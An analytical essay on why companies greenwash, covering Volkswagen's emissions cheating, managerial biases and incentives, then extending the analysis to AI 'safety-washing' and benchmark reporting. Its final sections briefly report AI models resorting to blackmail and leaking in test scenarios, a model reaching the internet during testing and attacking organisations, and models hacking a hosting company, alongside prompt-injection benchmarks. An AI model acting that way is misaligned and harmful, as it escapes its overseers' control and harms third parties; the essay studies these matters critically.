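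The food companies Consumption and Edible show how much internal factors matter. Both could easily have hidden a poor record. Edible's managers thought responsible conduct would help attract staff and let them learn from suppliers, and they carried out their policies even though most of their bonuses did not depend on it.

The sample was chosen for contrast, so the even split between three companies that faked it and three that muddled through doesn't show that the two are equally common. The data are from 2005 to 2007 and cannot establish causation. Some of the evidence of intent also comes from what critics said about the companies. "Emergent" means only that the leadership did not intend the gap, which may still have been intentional in a regional office. For example, a regional head at Silicon deliberately withdrew from a project with an education ministry, citing a lack of local acceptance.

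Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2016) propose in *Grammar of decoupling* that deception shows in the linguistic form of a company's claims and not in their content. If so, outsiders could detect it without conducting hundreds of interviews. I would be cautious about using this to accuse a particular company, because studies of tone and readability have often contradicted each other.

### Testing inertia and internal communication

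Inertia and internal communication have the weakest support among the organizational drivers, since none of the studies above measures either directly. One company in the interviews, the bank Capital, does fit inertia well. It adopted its policies in 2004, later than the others. Its managers saw business opportunities in them, but its record was mediocre when the researchers visited. Later ratings suggested that it improved. Anyone who judged Capital in 2005 might have called it a greenwasher, although its mediocre record was mostly due to its late start.

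The working paper on conference calls gives some reason to doubt that delay explains most green talk. A green-talk score one standard deviation higher was associated with 9.8% more environmental incidents and 11.3% more direct carbon emissions the next year, and with no more green patents over the next three years. But some changes, such as replacing a power station, can take longer than a year. The paper also compares levels rather than changes, so a very dirty company that was improving would still look bad.

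A better test would track the gap between promise and practice after each announcement. A gap caused by inertia should shrink with time and be widest after a merger or a change of chief executive, while a gap caused by a bonus should last as long as the bonus does.

Poor internal communication should sometimes lead a company to undersell its product. If its mistakes nearly always make the product look better, something is selecting them, such as a marketing department that checks only the disappointing numbers. Energy labels would be a good way to test this, because an outside laboratory can measure the true figure.

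### Volkswagen

Volkswagen installed "defeat devices", designed to cheat emissions tests, in 11 million vehicles while advertising its diesel cars as clean. In 2015, before the scandal broke, the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices named the company best in its class. This was greenwashing by any definition, because the company's environmental record was poor, its claims were false and some people there knew it.

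The Volkswagen emissions scandal is hard to explain with the 2011 framework because the emissions rule was strict. The possible penalty under the US Clean Air Act was up to $18 billion, according to a Columbia Business School article published soon after the scandal broke.

Early organizational explanations of greenwashing were mostly suspicion. Blome and colleagues reported that many experts blamed leadership and incentive schemes, but noted that the case was unresolved. The evidence from Volkswagen is more specific. According to the facts the company accepted when it settled criminal charges with the US Justice Department in January 2017, supervisors realized that they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet the new US emissions limits and sell, so they turned to software that detected when a car was being tested. When some employees objected in 2006, a supervisor told them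 to continue and not to get caught.

That rules out inertia and poor communication as the origin of the fraud. Advertising staff who trusted the official test results would have written the same advertisements in good faith, but closer contact with the engineers would hardly have helped, because people in engine development were hiding the facts. The account is consistent with staff feeling unable to miss a target, in a company where objections went no further than the boss. This is closer to the German finding on obedience than to the framework's example of a publicity quota. The evidence on pay is weaker, because the agreed facts include much more about what people did than about what they earned for it.

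Burbano emphasized weak enforcement of *advertising* law in the Columbia article, which predicted that any FTC fines would be "paltry". But the FTC was later party to a 2016 settlement that required Volkswagen to spend up to $10 billion buying back cars and compensating their owners.

I doubt that weak advertising law made much difference here. A slightly larger advertising fine would not have deterred people willing to risk $18 billion, and the FTC had little reason to question a car that had passed its official test.

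Weak checking of the emissions rule itself probably mattered far more. With an $18 billion penalty, the expected cost of cheating is $1.8 billion if the chance of being caught is 10%, but only $180 million if it is 1%. A predictable laboratory test kept that chance low, while the strict limit raised the gain from cheating by making compliance expensive. The framework's "lax regulation" should therefore include poor inspection of companies' conduct as well as weak penalties for misleading claims.

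## Optimistic bias, narrow framing and hyperbolic discounting in managers

The expected harm to a company from a false claim depends on the actual chance of exposure, but managers act on their own estimate of that chance. In the third level of their framework, Delmas and Burbano describe errors in managers' thinking: optimistic bias, narrow decision framing and hyperbolic discounting. They expect these errors to matter more when enforcement is uncertain, and add that managers have few tools for judging whether a claim is greenwash.

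### Optimism about exposure and optimism about the target

Optimistic bias is an overly hopeful estimate of what will happen. It arises partly because people base their forecasts on their plan and imagine it succeeding, instead of looking up how similar plans turned out.

The evidence in the 2011 paper comes from a survey of new entrepreneurs. Eighty per cent put their own chance of success at 70% or better, and a third put it at 100%. On average, they gave a business like theirs a 59% chance. Their confidence was unrelated to things that predict success, such as education, supervisory experience and starting capital. The survey shows that the group was too optimistic, although some members may have had excellent prospects. People who start businesses are probably more optimistic than most, so the result may not apply to a marketing director at an established company.

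Even a small underestimate of the risk of exposure can lead a manager to make a false claim that is bad for the company. Suppose the claim would bring the company $2 million and exposure would cost it $50 million. If the true risk of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is $2.5 million, which is more than the gain. A manager who believes the risk is 3% expects to lose only $1.5 million, so she makes the claim.

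The claim breaks even at a risk of 4%. If she always believes the risk to be three fifths of what it is, her bias changes the decision only when the true risk is between 4% and about 6.7%. At a true risk of 10%, she believes 6% and keeps quiet, as she should. At 2%, a manager with accurate beliefs would make the false claim too. Where a regulator hardly ever acts, many false claims may be profitable even when the risk is estimated correctly, so optimism doesn't change the decision. This qualifies the argument that weak regulation gives managers' biases more influence. Unpredictable enforcement may well do so, but when everyone knows that enforcement is negligible, biases have little effect.

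This manager knows her claim is false and is wrong only about the consequences. A manager who is optimistic about meeting a target believes what she announces. Suppose a plan to halve emissions depends on a new furnace, a grid connection and a supplier's cooperation. If each has an independent 80% chance of being in place on time, the chance that all three will be is only 51%. A manager who pictures the plan working sees three likely events and announces the target in good faith.

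Raising the penalty for exposure to $100 million stops the manager with the false claim even if she still believes the risk is 3%, because her expected loss is now $3 million. It has less effect on the manager who expects to meet her target, because she sees little reason to worry about a penalty for missing it. She would learn more from a list of how late the company's last ten projects finished. Delmas and Burbano similarly advise managers to assess carefully how quickly their firm can change.

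It is hard to say how common sincere optimism about targets is. In a survey by the consultancy EY, reported by Sustainability Online, only 47% of finance leaders believed that companies would achieve their stated sustainability targets. The headline uses the phrase "very likely", so some of the others may only have been less sure. The survey seems to be weak evidence against sincere optimism, because the figure is about companies in general. The entrepreneurs were much less confident about businesses like theirs than about their own, so a finance director could likewise doubt other companies' targets and still believe in her own.

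### Narrow decision framing

Narrow framing means making each decision in isolation. For example, people who learn that they will lose their jobs often don't cut their spending, as if their future income didn't affect what they can afford now.

An invented case shows how managers can approve a claim that their company won't honour, without lying or making a wrong forecast. A cosmetics company considers announcing that all its bottles will be recyclable. The campaign costs $1 million and will bring in $3 million of profit before that cost, so the managers approve it. Changing the bottles costs $5 million, but they don't consider this until a year later, when the campaign has already brought in its customers. Spending the $5 million now seems to gain the company nothing, so they reject the change. If they had considered the campaign and the new bottles together at the start, they would have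 seen a loss of $3 million and not made the announcement.

The 2011 paper proposes using incentives to counteract the bias, because the way a company evaluates performance influences how broadly its managers frame decisions. In the cosmetics company, a bonus that depended on both the campaign and the bottles would have led managers to consider the two together. If this is right, narrow framing is hardly a separate driver from incentives, since judging managers campaign by campaign teaches them to think one campaign at a time.

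Outside surveys of managers, the closest evidence on framing is about attention. *Management attention to climate risk reduces corporate greenwashing through green innovation* uses 7,556 yearly observations of Chinese listed companies from 2012 to 2022. Companies whose managers paid more attention to climate risk greenwashed less afterwards, partly because they obtained more green patents. But attention to a subject is different from a broad view of a decision, since a manager could think about climate risk every day and still approve advertisements one at a time. The part of the effect that comes from patents also concerns companies' environmental actions, which the 2011 framework takes as fixed.

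### Hyperbolic discounting

People usually value a future benefit less than an immediate one. A steady discounter reduces its value by the same proportion for each year of delay, while a hyperbolic discounter reduces it sharply for the first delay and much less for any further delay. Hyperbolic discounting produces preference reversals, as when someone intends to start saving next year but prefers to spend when next year comes.

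Delmas and Burbano suggest that hyperbolic discounting could make a manager back out of a green programme, and a numerical example shows how. Suppose green work costs 50 when the company does it and returns 80 a year later. The manager counts every future amount, however distant, at 0.6 of its value. The table compares her with two people who discount at a constant rate, one patient and one impatient.

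| Manager | Value when planned a year ahead | Value when the year comes |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic: all future amounts count at 0.6 | 0.6 × (80 − 50) = +18 | −50 + 48 = −2 |
| Steady, 0.9 a year | −45 + 64.8 = +19.8 | −50 + 72 = +22 |
| Steady, 0.6 a year | −30 + 28.8 = −1.2 | −50 + 48 = −2 |

The hyperbolic manager likes the plan and announces it, but a year later the work looks like a small loss, so she puts it off. The patient steady manager announces the same plan and carries it out. When the work is due, the impatient steady manager dislikes it as much as the hyperbolic manager does, but he also disliked it a year earlier, so he is lying if he announces the plan.

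The hyperbolic manager can repeat her mistake every year. When the work falls due, doing it is worth −2 to her, while doing it next year again seems worth +18. A fine of 5 for missing the date won't change her mind, because postponing looks better by 20. The fine has to exceed 20. (The 0.6 is only illustrative, and the example ignores the benefits lost through a year's delay, which would make postponing less attractive.)

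Economists call her naive if she doesn't foresee the reversal and sophisticated if she does. The naive manager is sincere, at least the first time. If a sophisticated manager announces the programme and does nothing to hold herself to it, she is predicting something she doesn't expect to happen. She may honestly want the work done, but readers take the announcement as a forecast, so it misleads them just as a lie would.

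A sophisticated manager might also announce the programme because she foresees the reversal and hopes a public promise will make it too embarrassing to back out. Her promise would be sincere, and it can work. She knows that if she puts the work off she will never do it, so when the time comes she compares −2 for doing the work with 0 for never doing it. A penalty of 5 is now enough to make her follow through.

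Offering managers a binding contract tests their sincerity better than asking about their intentions. At the time of the announcement, both kinds of hyperbolic manager would willingly sign a binding order for next year's work because they value it at +18, while the impatient steady manager would avoid signing.

### A survey of all three biases

The most direct test of these biases was published after the literature reviews that found no work on them. In *Cognitive biases and greenwashing in corporate sustainability*, Oberoi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 people from firms involved with green products and activities in different parts of India. Using a structural equation model, they found that over-optimism, narrow framing and hyperbolic discounting all influenced the tendency to greenwash. They also tested whether audits and market gain changed the strength of these links,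 and used 50 online interviews and 124 posts and comments to study how people understand and respond to environmental deception.

The result supports the 2011 framework, but a survey that questions each person once is a weak way to detect these biases. It can't show whether a manager who puts the risk of exposure at 3% is accurate or is underestimating a real risk of 5%.

Hyperbolic discounting is even harder to detect, because it involves a manager changing their mind. In the table above, the hyperbolic manager and the impatient steady manager give the same answer when the work is due and differ only in what they said a year earlier.

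The causation could also run the other way. A manager whose company has made false claims for years without trouble may have learned that the risk is low. As in the German survey of purchasing managers, cynics may also give gloomy answers to every question.

Researchers could better test for optimistic bias by asking managers to estimate when a green project will finish and how likely a claim is to draw a complaint, then comparing those estimates with what happened. To test for hyperbolic discounting, they could ask the same managers about the same project twice, a year apart.

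### Short horizons are not hyperbolic discounting

Several studies of Chinese companies link greenwashing to short-sighted managers. Yu, Qiu and Qiao (2025), in *Managerial decision horizon and corporate greenwashing*, studied listed companies from 2011 to 2021 and found more greenwashing where managers had shorter decision horizons, partly because these companies invested less in the environment. The effect was stronger in companies short of money, and weaker in those with more women executives or with site visits from investors. *Managerial myopia, technological innovation and greenwashing* (2025) also reports that companies with more short-sighted managers greenwash more, especially heavy polluters and companies with trouble raising finance.

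Managers can have short horizons for reasons other than hyperbolic discounting, so these results don't by themselves show that managers discount hyperbolically. Suppose a manager will retire before the return of 80 arrives and cares only about results during her time in charge. For her, the work has a cost of 50 and no return, both when she plans it and when it falls due. Her preference never reverses, and more self-knowledge wouldn't change it. If she announces the programme, she already knows that she won't carry it out.

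The two explanations call for different remedies. Paying part of the retiring manager's bonus five years after she leaves would give her a reason to care about the 80. It would do much less for a hyperbolic manager, who already values distant returns but has trouble with immediate costs, and so needs a deadline or a signed contract.

Their predictions also differ, since greenwashing by managers close to retirement should increase at the end of their careers, while hyperbolic discounting could appear at any age. *Going green or greenwashing*, by Peng, Anderson and colleagues, studies Chinese listed companies from 2009 to 2020 and singles out those with younger executives, those in financial difficulty and those in highly competitive markets. The result for younger executives doesn't look like a retirement effect, but it isn't evidence of hyperbolic discounting either, because younger executives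 may want quick results in the hope of a promotion.

Companies can also act impatiently because they lack money. A company that can't borrow may have to refuse work that costs 50 and returns 80, however patient its managers are. Both studies of short-sighted managers found stronger effects in companies with financing problems, so a shortage of cash may explain part of what looks like myopia.

### Optimistic chief executives and lower emissions

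Optimism may also reduce companies' emissions. In the working paper *Leading Organisational Sustainability*, Das and Saha (2025) studied 1,600 listed US firms from 2010 to 2020 and found lower greenhouse gas emissions under optimistic chief executives. They suggest that optimists are more willing to invest in new technology and to keep going after early failures.

The optimism score is based on chief executives' stock options. If a chief executive holds options to buy shares at $20 when the market price is $35, the options are 75% "in the money", and the score is 0.75. A chief executive who could cash in and doesn't is assumed to expect the price to rise further. Within the same company over time, emissions were about 2.8% lower when the score was one point higher.

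The score also rises with the share price, even if the chief executive hasn't become more optimistic, so the result may mean only that companies emit slightly less, other things being equal, in years when their shares have done well. The paper's tables mark the estimates for supply-chain emissions and for total emissions per dollar of revenue as statistically significant, but each is only about 1.3 times its standard error, and significance usually requires about twice. The paper also reports 20,127 yearly observations, but 1,600 firms could supply at most 17,600 over eleven years.

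Even a solid result would not contradict the 2011 framework, because Das and Saha measured companies' emissions, not their claims. An optimistic manager might promise to cut emissions by 30% and achieve 10%, while a less optimistic rival promises nothing and achieves 5%. The optimist would have cut emissions more but would also have the larger gap between promised and actual cuts.

In *CEO overconfidence and CSR decoupling*, Su and Sauerwald (2019) studied S&P 500 companies from 2006 to 2014. They found that companies with overconfident chief executives had a larger gap between the optimistic tone of their reports on corporate social responsibility (CSR) and their actual record. This is better evidence for the framework than anything on emissions alone. However, it covers social as well as environmental matters, and the gap can also widen because the record gets worse. Overconfidence also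 differs slightly from optimism, since it means thinking too highly of one's own abilities rather than expecting things to go well in general.

Other research on overconfidence has mixed findings. The Conversation's *Overconfident CEOs are less socially responsible* describes research, also based on stock options, in which overconfident chief executives invested less in social responsibility. *CFO overconfidence, environmental violations and firm performance* reports more environmental violations at companies with overconfident finance chiefs. But research described on a London School of Economics blog links chief executives' hubris to more environmental innovation.

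Jannis Kreinhop reviewed 62 studies of overconfidence and social responsibility, and Universität Hamburg's *Neue Publikation* (2026) summarizes the results as a mixture of positive, negative, conditional and nonlinear effects. Kreinhop attributes much of the disagreement to differences in how the studies measure overconfidence and social responsibility. Most of the studies use company-level proxies for a chief executive's state of mind, so they provide little evidence about how overconfidence leads to any particular decision.

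### Whether self-interest explains the same conduct

Managers could behave in all these ways without any bias. The false claim that brings the company $2 million and carries a 5% risk of a $50 million loss costs the company $500,000 on average. But if the manager earns a $20,000 bonus for the campaign and would lose $200,000 in pay and prospects if it went wrong, she gains $10,000 on average. She can estimate the risk accurately and still make the claim, because other people bear most of the cost.

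| What the manager does | Explanation from bias | Explanation from self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a claim that is a bad bet for the company | Underestimates the risk | Most of the loss falls on shareholders |
| Announces green work and puts it off | Changes her mind when the cost is due | Never meant to do it |
| Ignores future damage to reputation | Decides each campaign in isolation | Will have left by then |

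Besides the American findings on executives' pay and job security, there is some evidence from China that greenwashing pays managers. Dong, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Benefits of hypocrisy*, analysed 12,312 yearly observations of Chinese listed companies and found higher executive pay where the gap between disclosure and performance was larger. The effect was small, with pay about 1.3% higher when the gap was one standard deviation wider. Because the study relied on the common gap score, it gives only modest support to the idea that managers greenwash out of self-interest.

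Character may matter too. In *Greenwashing and CEO Integrity*, Hofmann classified chief executives as truthful or deceptive from the language of their shareholder letters and found that integrity affected greenwashing on social media. If deceptive executives greenwash more, presumably at least some of them do so knowingly. But the finding depends on being able to identify deceptive people from their writing.

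Peng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that companies respond to the risk of detection. China built a national network of air-quality monitors, and companies farther from a monitor were more likely to greenwash. Managers who weigh the risk of detection would behave this way, but they could still underestimate that risk. Suppose the true risk of exposure is 10% near a monitor and 5% far from one, and greenwashing is worthwhile only if the risk is below 4%. A manager who estimated the risk accurately would not greenwash in either place. A manager who estimated it at three fifths of its true level would expect 6% and 3%, and would greenwash only far from the monitor.

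Bias and self-interest can together make managers optimistic about exposure. In *Cognitive Biases and Moral-Regulatory Mechanisms in White-Collar Crime*, Dote-Pardo, Severino-González and colleagues (2026) reviewed 107 studies and describe three competing explanations of misconduct: a "miscalibrated but essentially rational calculus", a gradual loss of moral self-control, and structural causes largely independent of what anyone thinks. They note that financial studies usually infer overconfidence from behaviour instead of measuring it. Much greenwashing is legal, so findings about criminals are an imperfect guide to it, but inferring overconfidence from behaviour is a problem there too.

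An experiment could test whether managers make false claims because they underestimate the risk of exposure or because they want a bonus. Researchers could show managers a false but profitable claim, let them decide whether to publish it, and then tell them the true risk of exposure. Managers who had underestimated the risk should withdraw the claim, while those acting for a bonus should keep it.

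*What Drives Carbon-Reducing Investments?* (Hahn, Pioch and colleagues, 2025) already used a suitable method, presenting professional managers with invented business situations and varying the details. Managers who cared about nature or believed strongly in business ethics invested more in cutting carbon, but these personal differences did not alter the overall influence of profit, carbon-conscious investors and disclosure rules. Under the 2011 framework, individual differences should change how companies respond to outside pressure, but only a few such interactions appeared in the experiment. It tested values and attitudes to risk in investment decisions, not the three biases in decisions about what to say.

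### When a committee decides

Most corporate claims need more than one person's approval, which can offset an individual's bias. Suppose three directors estimate the risk of exposure at 3%, 5% and 7%, and the claim is profitable only if the risk is below 4%. If they use the average, 5%, they reject the claim, although the most optimistic director would have approved it alone. Averaging helps here because their errors differ. If all three rely on the same briefing from the team that wants to run the campaign, they may all estimate 3% and approve the claim.

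The approval rule also affects how likely a company is to publish an unsafe claim. Suppose ten departments can each publish their own claims, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a particular claim to be safe. The chance that at least one publishes it is 65%. If three people must all approve the claim, each with the same independent chance of error, the chance falls to 0.1%. This is a good argument for the 2011 advice to centralize decisions about environmental communication, but it also means one nervous person can block a true claim.

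A committee can also reverse its preferences when none of its members do. For example, two directors might consider the green work that costs 50 and returns 80 a year later. Each discounts at a constant rate, one with an annual discount factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.3. A year before the work is due to start, it is worth +19.8 to the patient director and −7.8 to the impatient one, an average of +6, so they announce it. When the year comes, it is worth +22 and −26, an average of −2, so they put it off. The company behaves like a hyperbolic discounter even though both directors have been consistent.

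Evidence suggests that board oversight helps if directors know the subject and have something at stake. Su and Sauerwald found that an overconfident chief executive had less effect on the gap between words and record when outside directors had expertise in social responsibility and incentives from owning shares. *CEO power and corporate social responsibility decoupling* reports a wider gap at US companies with more powerful chief executives between 2002 and 2017, and attributes it to managers using their power. An optimistic chief executive whom nobody dares to contradict would produce the same result. The forecasts that directors saw before approving a target would help to distinguish self-interest from optimism, because a self-interested chief executive has a reason to hide a bad forecast from the board, while an optimist may never have asked for one.

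## What greenwashing would mean for AI safety claims

Delmas and Burbano's 2011 framework starts from how much a company pollutes and what it says about its pollution. An AI developer's public claims are as easy to collect as an oil company's, but its safety performance is much harder to establish, which limits how much of the framework applies to AI.

### The drivers applied to ethical AI

In the early 2020s, business ethicists extended the idea of greenwashing to companies' claims about ethical AI and called it "machinewashing". The term covers misleading words and pictures, omissions, lobbying, and symbolic acts such as setting up an ethics board that achieves nothing.

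The external drivers of greenwashing apply to AI developers almost unchanged. Uncertain regulation again comes first, because a company can publish grand ethical principles without legal risk when few binding rules exist. Customers, investors and rivals create pressure to make false claims, and campaigners and journalists watch for them.

The ethicists took over much less of the organizational and individual levels. They mention firm characteristics, incentives and ethical climate, but not inertia or poor internal communication. They reduce the three biases to a remark about managers' limited rationality. One reason is that they define machinewashing as a strategy. If a marketing team overstates a model's safety because the testers never told it about a failure, nobody has adopted a strategy, but the 2011 definition of greenwashing could still include that case.

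The ethicists add another motive, heading off stricter laws. Delmas and Burbano treat weak regulation as a cause of greenwashing. If reassuring claims persuade legislators that rules are unnecessary, weak regulation is also an effect, and the two reinforce each other. The ethicists argued entirely by analogy, so this is a hypothesis about AI companies.

### What has changed since then

The same writers listed ways in which AI differs from pollution: few watchdogs, opaque systems and harms that are hard to see.

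The point about watchdogs is the most outdated. Government institutes and independent laboratories now test leading models, and researchers can do so without special access. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, or standard tests. Five independent researchers, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran safety tests on up to 22 models. Checks on companies are less developed. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds’ 600% stock surge says a lot about how ‘AI washing’ became the new ‘greenwashing’*, points out that one auditor may test an AI system extensively while another only reads the paperwork and accepts it.

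AI systems are now only partly opaque to outsiders. Anyone can measure how a released model behaves without seeing its code, although the ethicists thought that outsiders could hardly assess an AI system unless the company shared its code or accepted an audit. But outsiders can't test a model that a company hasn't released, and they don't know which of its own results the company left out. They may not be able to test the same model twice, because companies can change the version behind a public service. Wang and colleagues note that they could not fully identify the versions they tested.

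Harms that have already happened are easier to see than they used to be. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) cites misinformation, bias and psychological harm. But a clean record reveals little about the risk of catastrophe. If the chance of a disaster were 1% a year, ten years without one would still be 90% likely, compared with 99.9% if the chance were 0.01% a year. Ten years without a disaster therefore barely help to distinguish a dangerous company from a safe one, whereas a power station's emissions appear in the first year's figures.

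### Safety-washing and AI washing

A company is safety-washing when it presents itself, its products or its research as safer, or as doing more for safety, than the facts support. As with greenwashing in the 2011 framework, this does not have to be intentional.

The LessWrong post *Safetywashing* proposed that word by analogy with Chevron's two-acre butterfly preserve, which reportedly cost the company little and featured in television advertising worth many millions. Its AI example is a start-up that was training models to operate every software interface and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". A commenter remembered hearing the word among AI ethicists in 2018.

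*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the same word for research that presents general improvements in AI as progress on safety. To detect it, Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. Each model's capability score was the weighted combination of its test scores that varied most across the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

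| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

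For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 68% on average. On the last three benchmarks in the table, more capable models tended to score worse. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current models, but anyone can repeat the method.

A safety result can be true even if safety scores correlate highly with general capabilities. If larger models repeat fewer medical myths, patients who consult them are safer, whatever caused the improvement. A company misleads people when it suggests that special safety work produced a gain that a bigger training run would have produced anyway. It can therefore be safety-washing, in the sense used by Ren and colleagues, even if everything it says about its product is true.

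"AI washing" usually means overstating what a product can do or falsely claiming that it uses AI. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary rule-based program rebranded as "AI-powered". Dhanorkar describes the shoe company Allbirds, whose share price rose 600% after it vaguely announced a move into AI. A company can also understate its use of AI, according to *AI-washing* (2025), a study of how consumers judge such claims.

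Most of these claims are about capability rather than harm. One type that Elsayed lists, "ethics/trustwashing", overlaps with safety-washing. Elsayed's example is a company that publishes an AI ethics pledge but has no policy, board or audits to support it.

### Which developers are "brown"?

The 2011 table sorts firms first by performance and then by what they say about it. An AI developer's safety performance could mean the harm its products have done, how its models behave in tests, how much care it takes before a release, or its effect on the overall danger from AI. A careful developer might do well on the first three and badly on the last if its success led less careful rivals to hurry.

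Test results look like the nearest equivalent to emissions figures. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In R-Judge, a model judges records of what an agent did, and the column below gives the share of harmless records it correctly cleared. InjecAgent tests whether a model resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it handles, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Higher scores are better on all three.

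| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst on this R-Judge measure. The benchmarks test different behaviour, so their disagreement doesn't invalidate any of them, but one can't substitute for another.

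Scoring rules can also make results misleading. AgentHarm's main score depends on how much of a harmful task the model completes, so a model that is too weak to finish scores as well as one that refuses. About 53% of R-Judge's records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would get an official score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

Desai and colleagues found a similar problem across 39 safety benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a bias benchmark, matched rankings on reasoning tests better than those on other bias tests. Yet BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models.

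A developer that chooses which benchmark to report can therefore largely choose its own column in the table. Environmental ratings also conflict, but the underlying emissions can be measured in tonnes, and AI safety has no equivalent unit.

For now, AI companies have a large say in what counts as safe. De and colleagues analysed 75 safety documents from three chatbot companies. The documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments, leave accountability unclear and describe governance largely in terms of internal committees.

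This is an interpretation of texts, and it depends on a broad idea of safety that includes equal access and accountability. A company that focused on preventing catastrophic misuse could do well by its own standard and poorly by the broader one. More measurement wouldn't settle that disagreement, because the two standards cover different things.

Assessing one claim at a time would be easier. Anyone with access to a model can check a claim that it refuses 98% of requests for help with weapons, even if nobody can say whether the company as a whole is "brown". This approach fits Lyon and Montgomery's definition of greenwashing as misleading communication. Weak penalties, eager investors and badly designed bonuses are still plausible reasons why a company would claim more than its evidence supports.

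Treating performance as fixed is harder to justify for AI, because a developer can sometimes change a model's behaviour overnight with an update, although deeper faults may take much longer to fix.

### Companies that advertise their own dangers

Delmas and Burbano's table has no category for firms that publicize their own bad performance. Patagonia was already an exception, and AI developers are a much bigger one. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models, including its own, resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios.

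The table needs another row:

| | Poor safety performance | Good safety performance |
|---|---|---|
| Positive claims | Safety-washing | Justified reassurance |
| No claims | Silence | Silence |
| Bad results or warnings | Candour | Needless alarm |

Needless alarm has a counterpart in environmental research, "brownwashing", in which a company understates its environmental achievements.

"Candour" may be too generous a word for publishing bad news, because some bad news makes the company look good. A warning that AI could destroy humanity is about the technology, not the company's own conduct, and it implies that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful. De and colleagues found that companies present the risks as vast and urgent, and themselves as responsible stewards.

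Admitting a fault in an AI model can also suggest that the model is capable. Wang and colleagues used fictional scenarios to test 21 models for blackmail and leaking, and those with more general knowledge tended to behave worse (a rank correlation of −0.44). A bad result on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model is capable, whereas an oil company gets no comparable benefit from a spill.

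A company may also publish a failure for the innocent reason that it expects a penalty for hiding it, as in Lyon and Maxwell's model.

Researchers could test these explanations by looking at which bad news companies publish. If the warnings are mainly advertising, companies would probably publicize faults that make their models seem powerful, such as skill at hacking, and play down those that make the companies seem careless, such as a skipped test or leaked customer data. Candid companies would probably publish both. Comparing the disclosures with outside testers' findings would help show which explanation fits better.

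### Keeping every promise and still misleading people

Suppose a developer promises to run ten specified tests for dangerous abilities before each release. It runs all ten, publishes the results and announces that it has followed its safety policy. The announcement is true, but many readers will take it to mean that the model is safe, and whether it is safe depends on whether the ten tests cover the dangers.

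The decoupling discussed so far has mostly been a gap between what a company promises and what it does. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) analyses means-ends decoupling, a gap between what a company does and what that was meant to achieve. Its examples come from voluntary standards for products such as timber, fish and coffee. Some studies have found that such standards help, while others have found little or no effect, or even harm.

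Wijen expects this gap to be widest in opaque fields, where it is hard to observe what companies do, trace its effects and measure the results. All three problems apply to AI safety. To prevent cheating, standard-setters in such fields write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them, so more companies comply. But uniform rules suit complicated and varied situations badly and leave companies little room for judgement. Getting companies to do what they promise can therefore widen the gap between what they do and what the rules are meant to achieve.

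Suppose two developers each spend $1 million testing a new model. One runs a fixed list of ten tests, and the other pays experts to look for whatever might be wrong with that model. An auditor can easily confirm that the first developer did what it promised, but the second developer's search is much harder to judge. Pressure for verifiable promises therefore favours the first developer, even if the second finds more problems.

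Wijen suggests designing rules with the whole system in mind, encouraging companies to adopt the goal as their own, and allowing special rules for special circumstances. These remedies reduce the trade-off but don't remove it. The argument is theoretical, so the size of the trade-off for AI is unknown.

The drivers identified in 2011 only partly explain this kind of misleading claim. Inertia can't explain it, because the company has kept its promise. Optimistic bias might explain it if managers overestimate what their tests can detect. Weak regulation might also explain it, because it lets companies decide how much testing is enough. Imitation could make the problem harder to notice. If every developer copied the same ten tests, an auditor would find them all fully compliant, and no company would report the dangers that the list leaves out.

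## Outside pressures on frontier AI developers

The laws on AI safety claims are much newer than those on green advertising. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August. Incidents at two developers tested both laws that summer. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

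### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and biological or nuclear incidents among these risks. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, ask for access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model.

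Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, allows these fines only for breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a measure that the Commission requested, refusing access to a model, or giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The list does not include misleading the public, so a developer that exaggerated its safety record in advertisements but answered the Commission honestly might break consumer law but would give the AI Office little reason to fine it.

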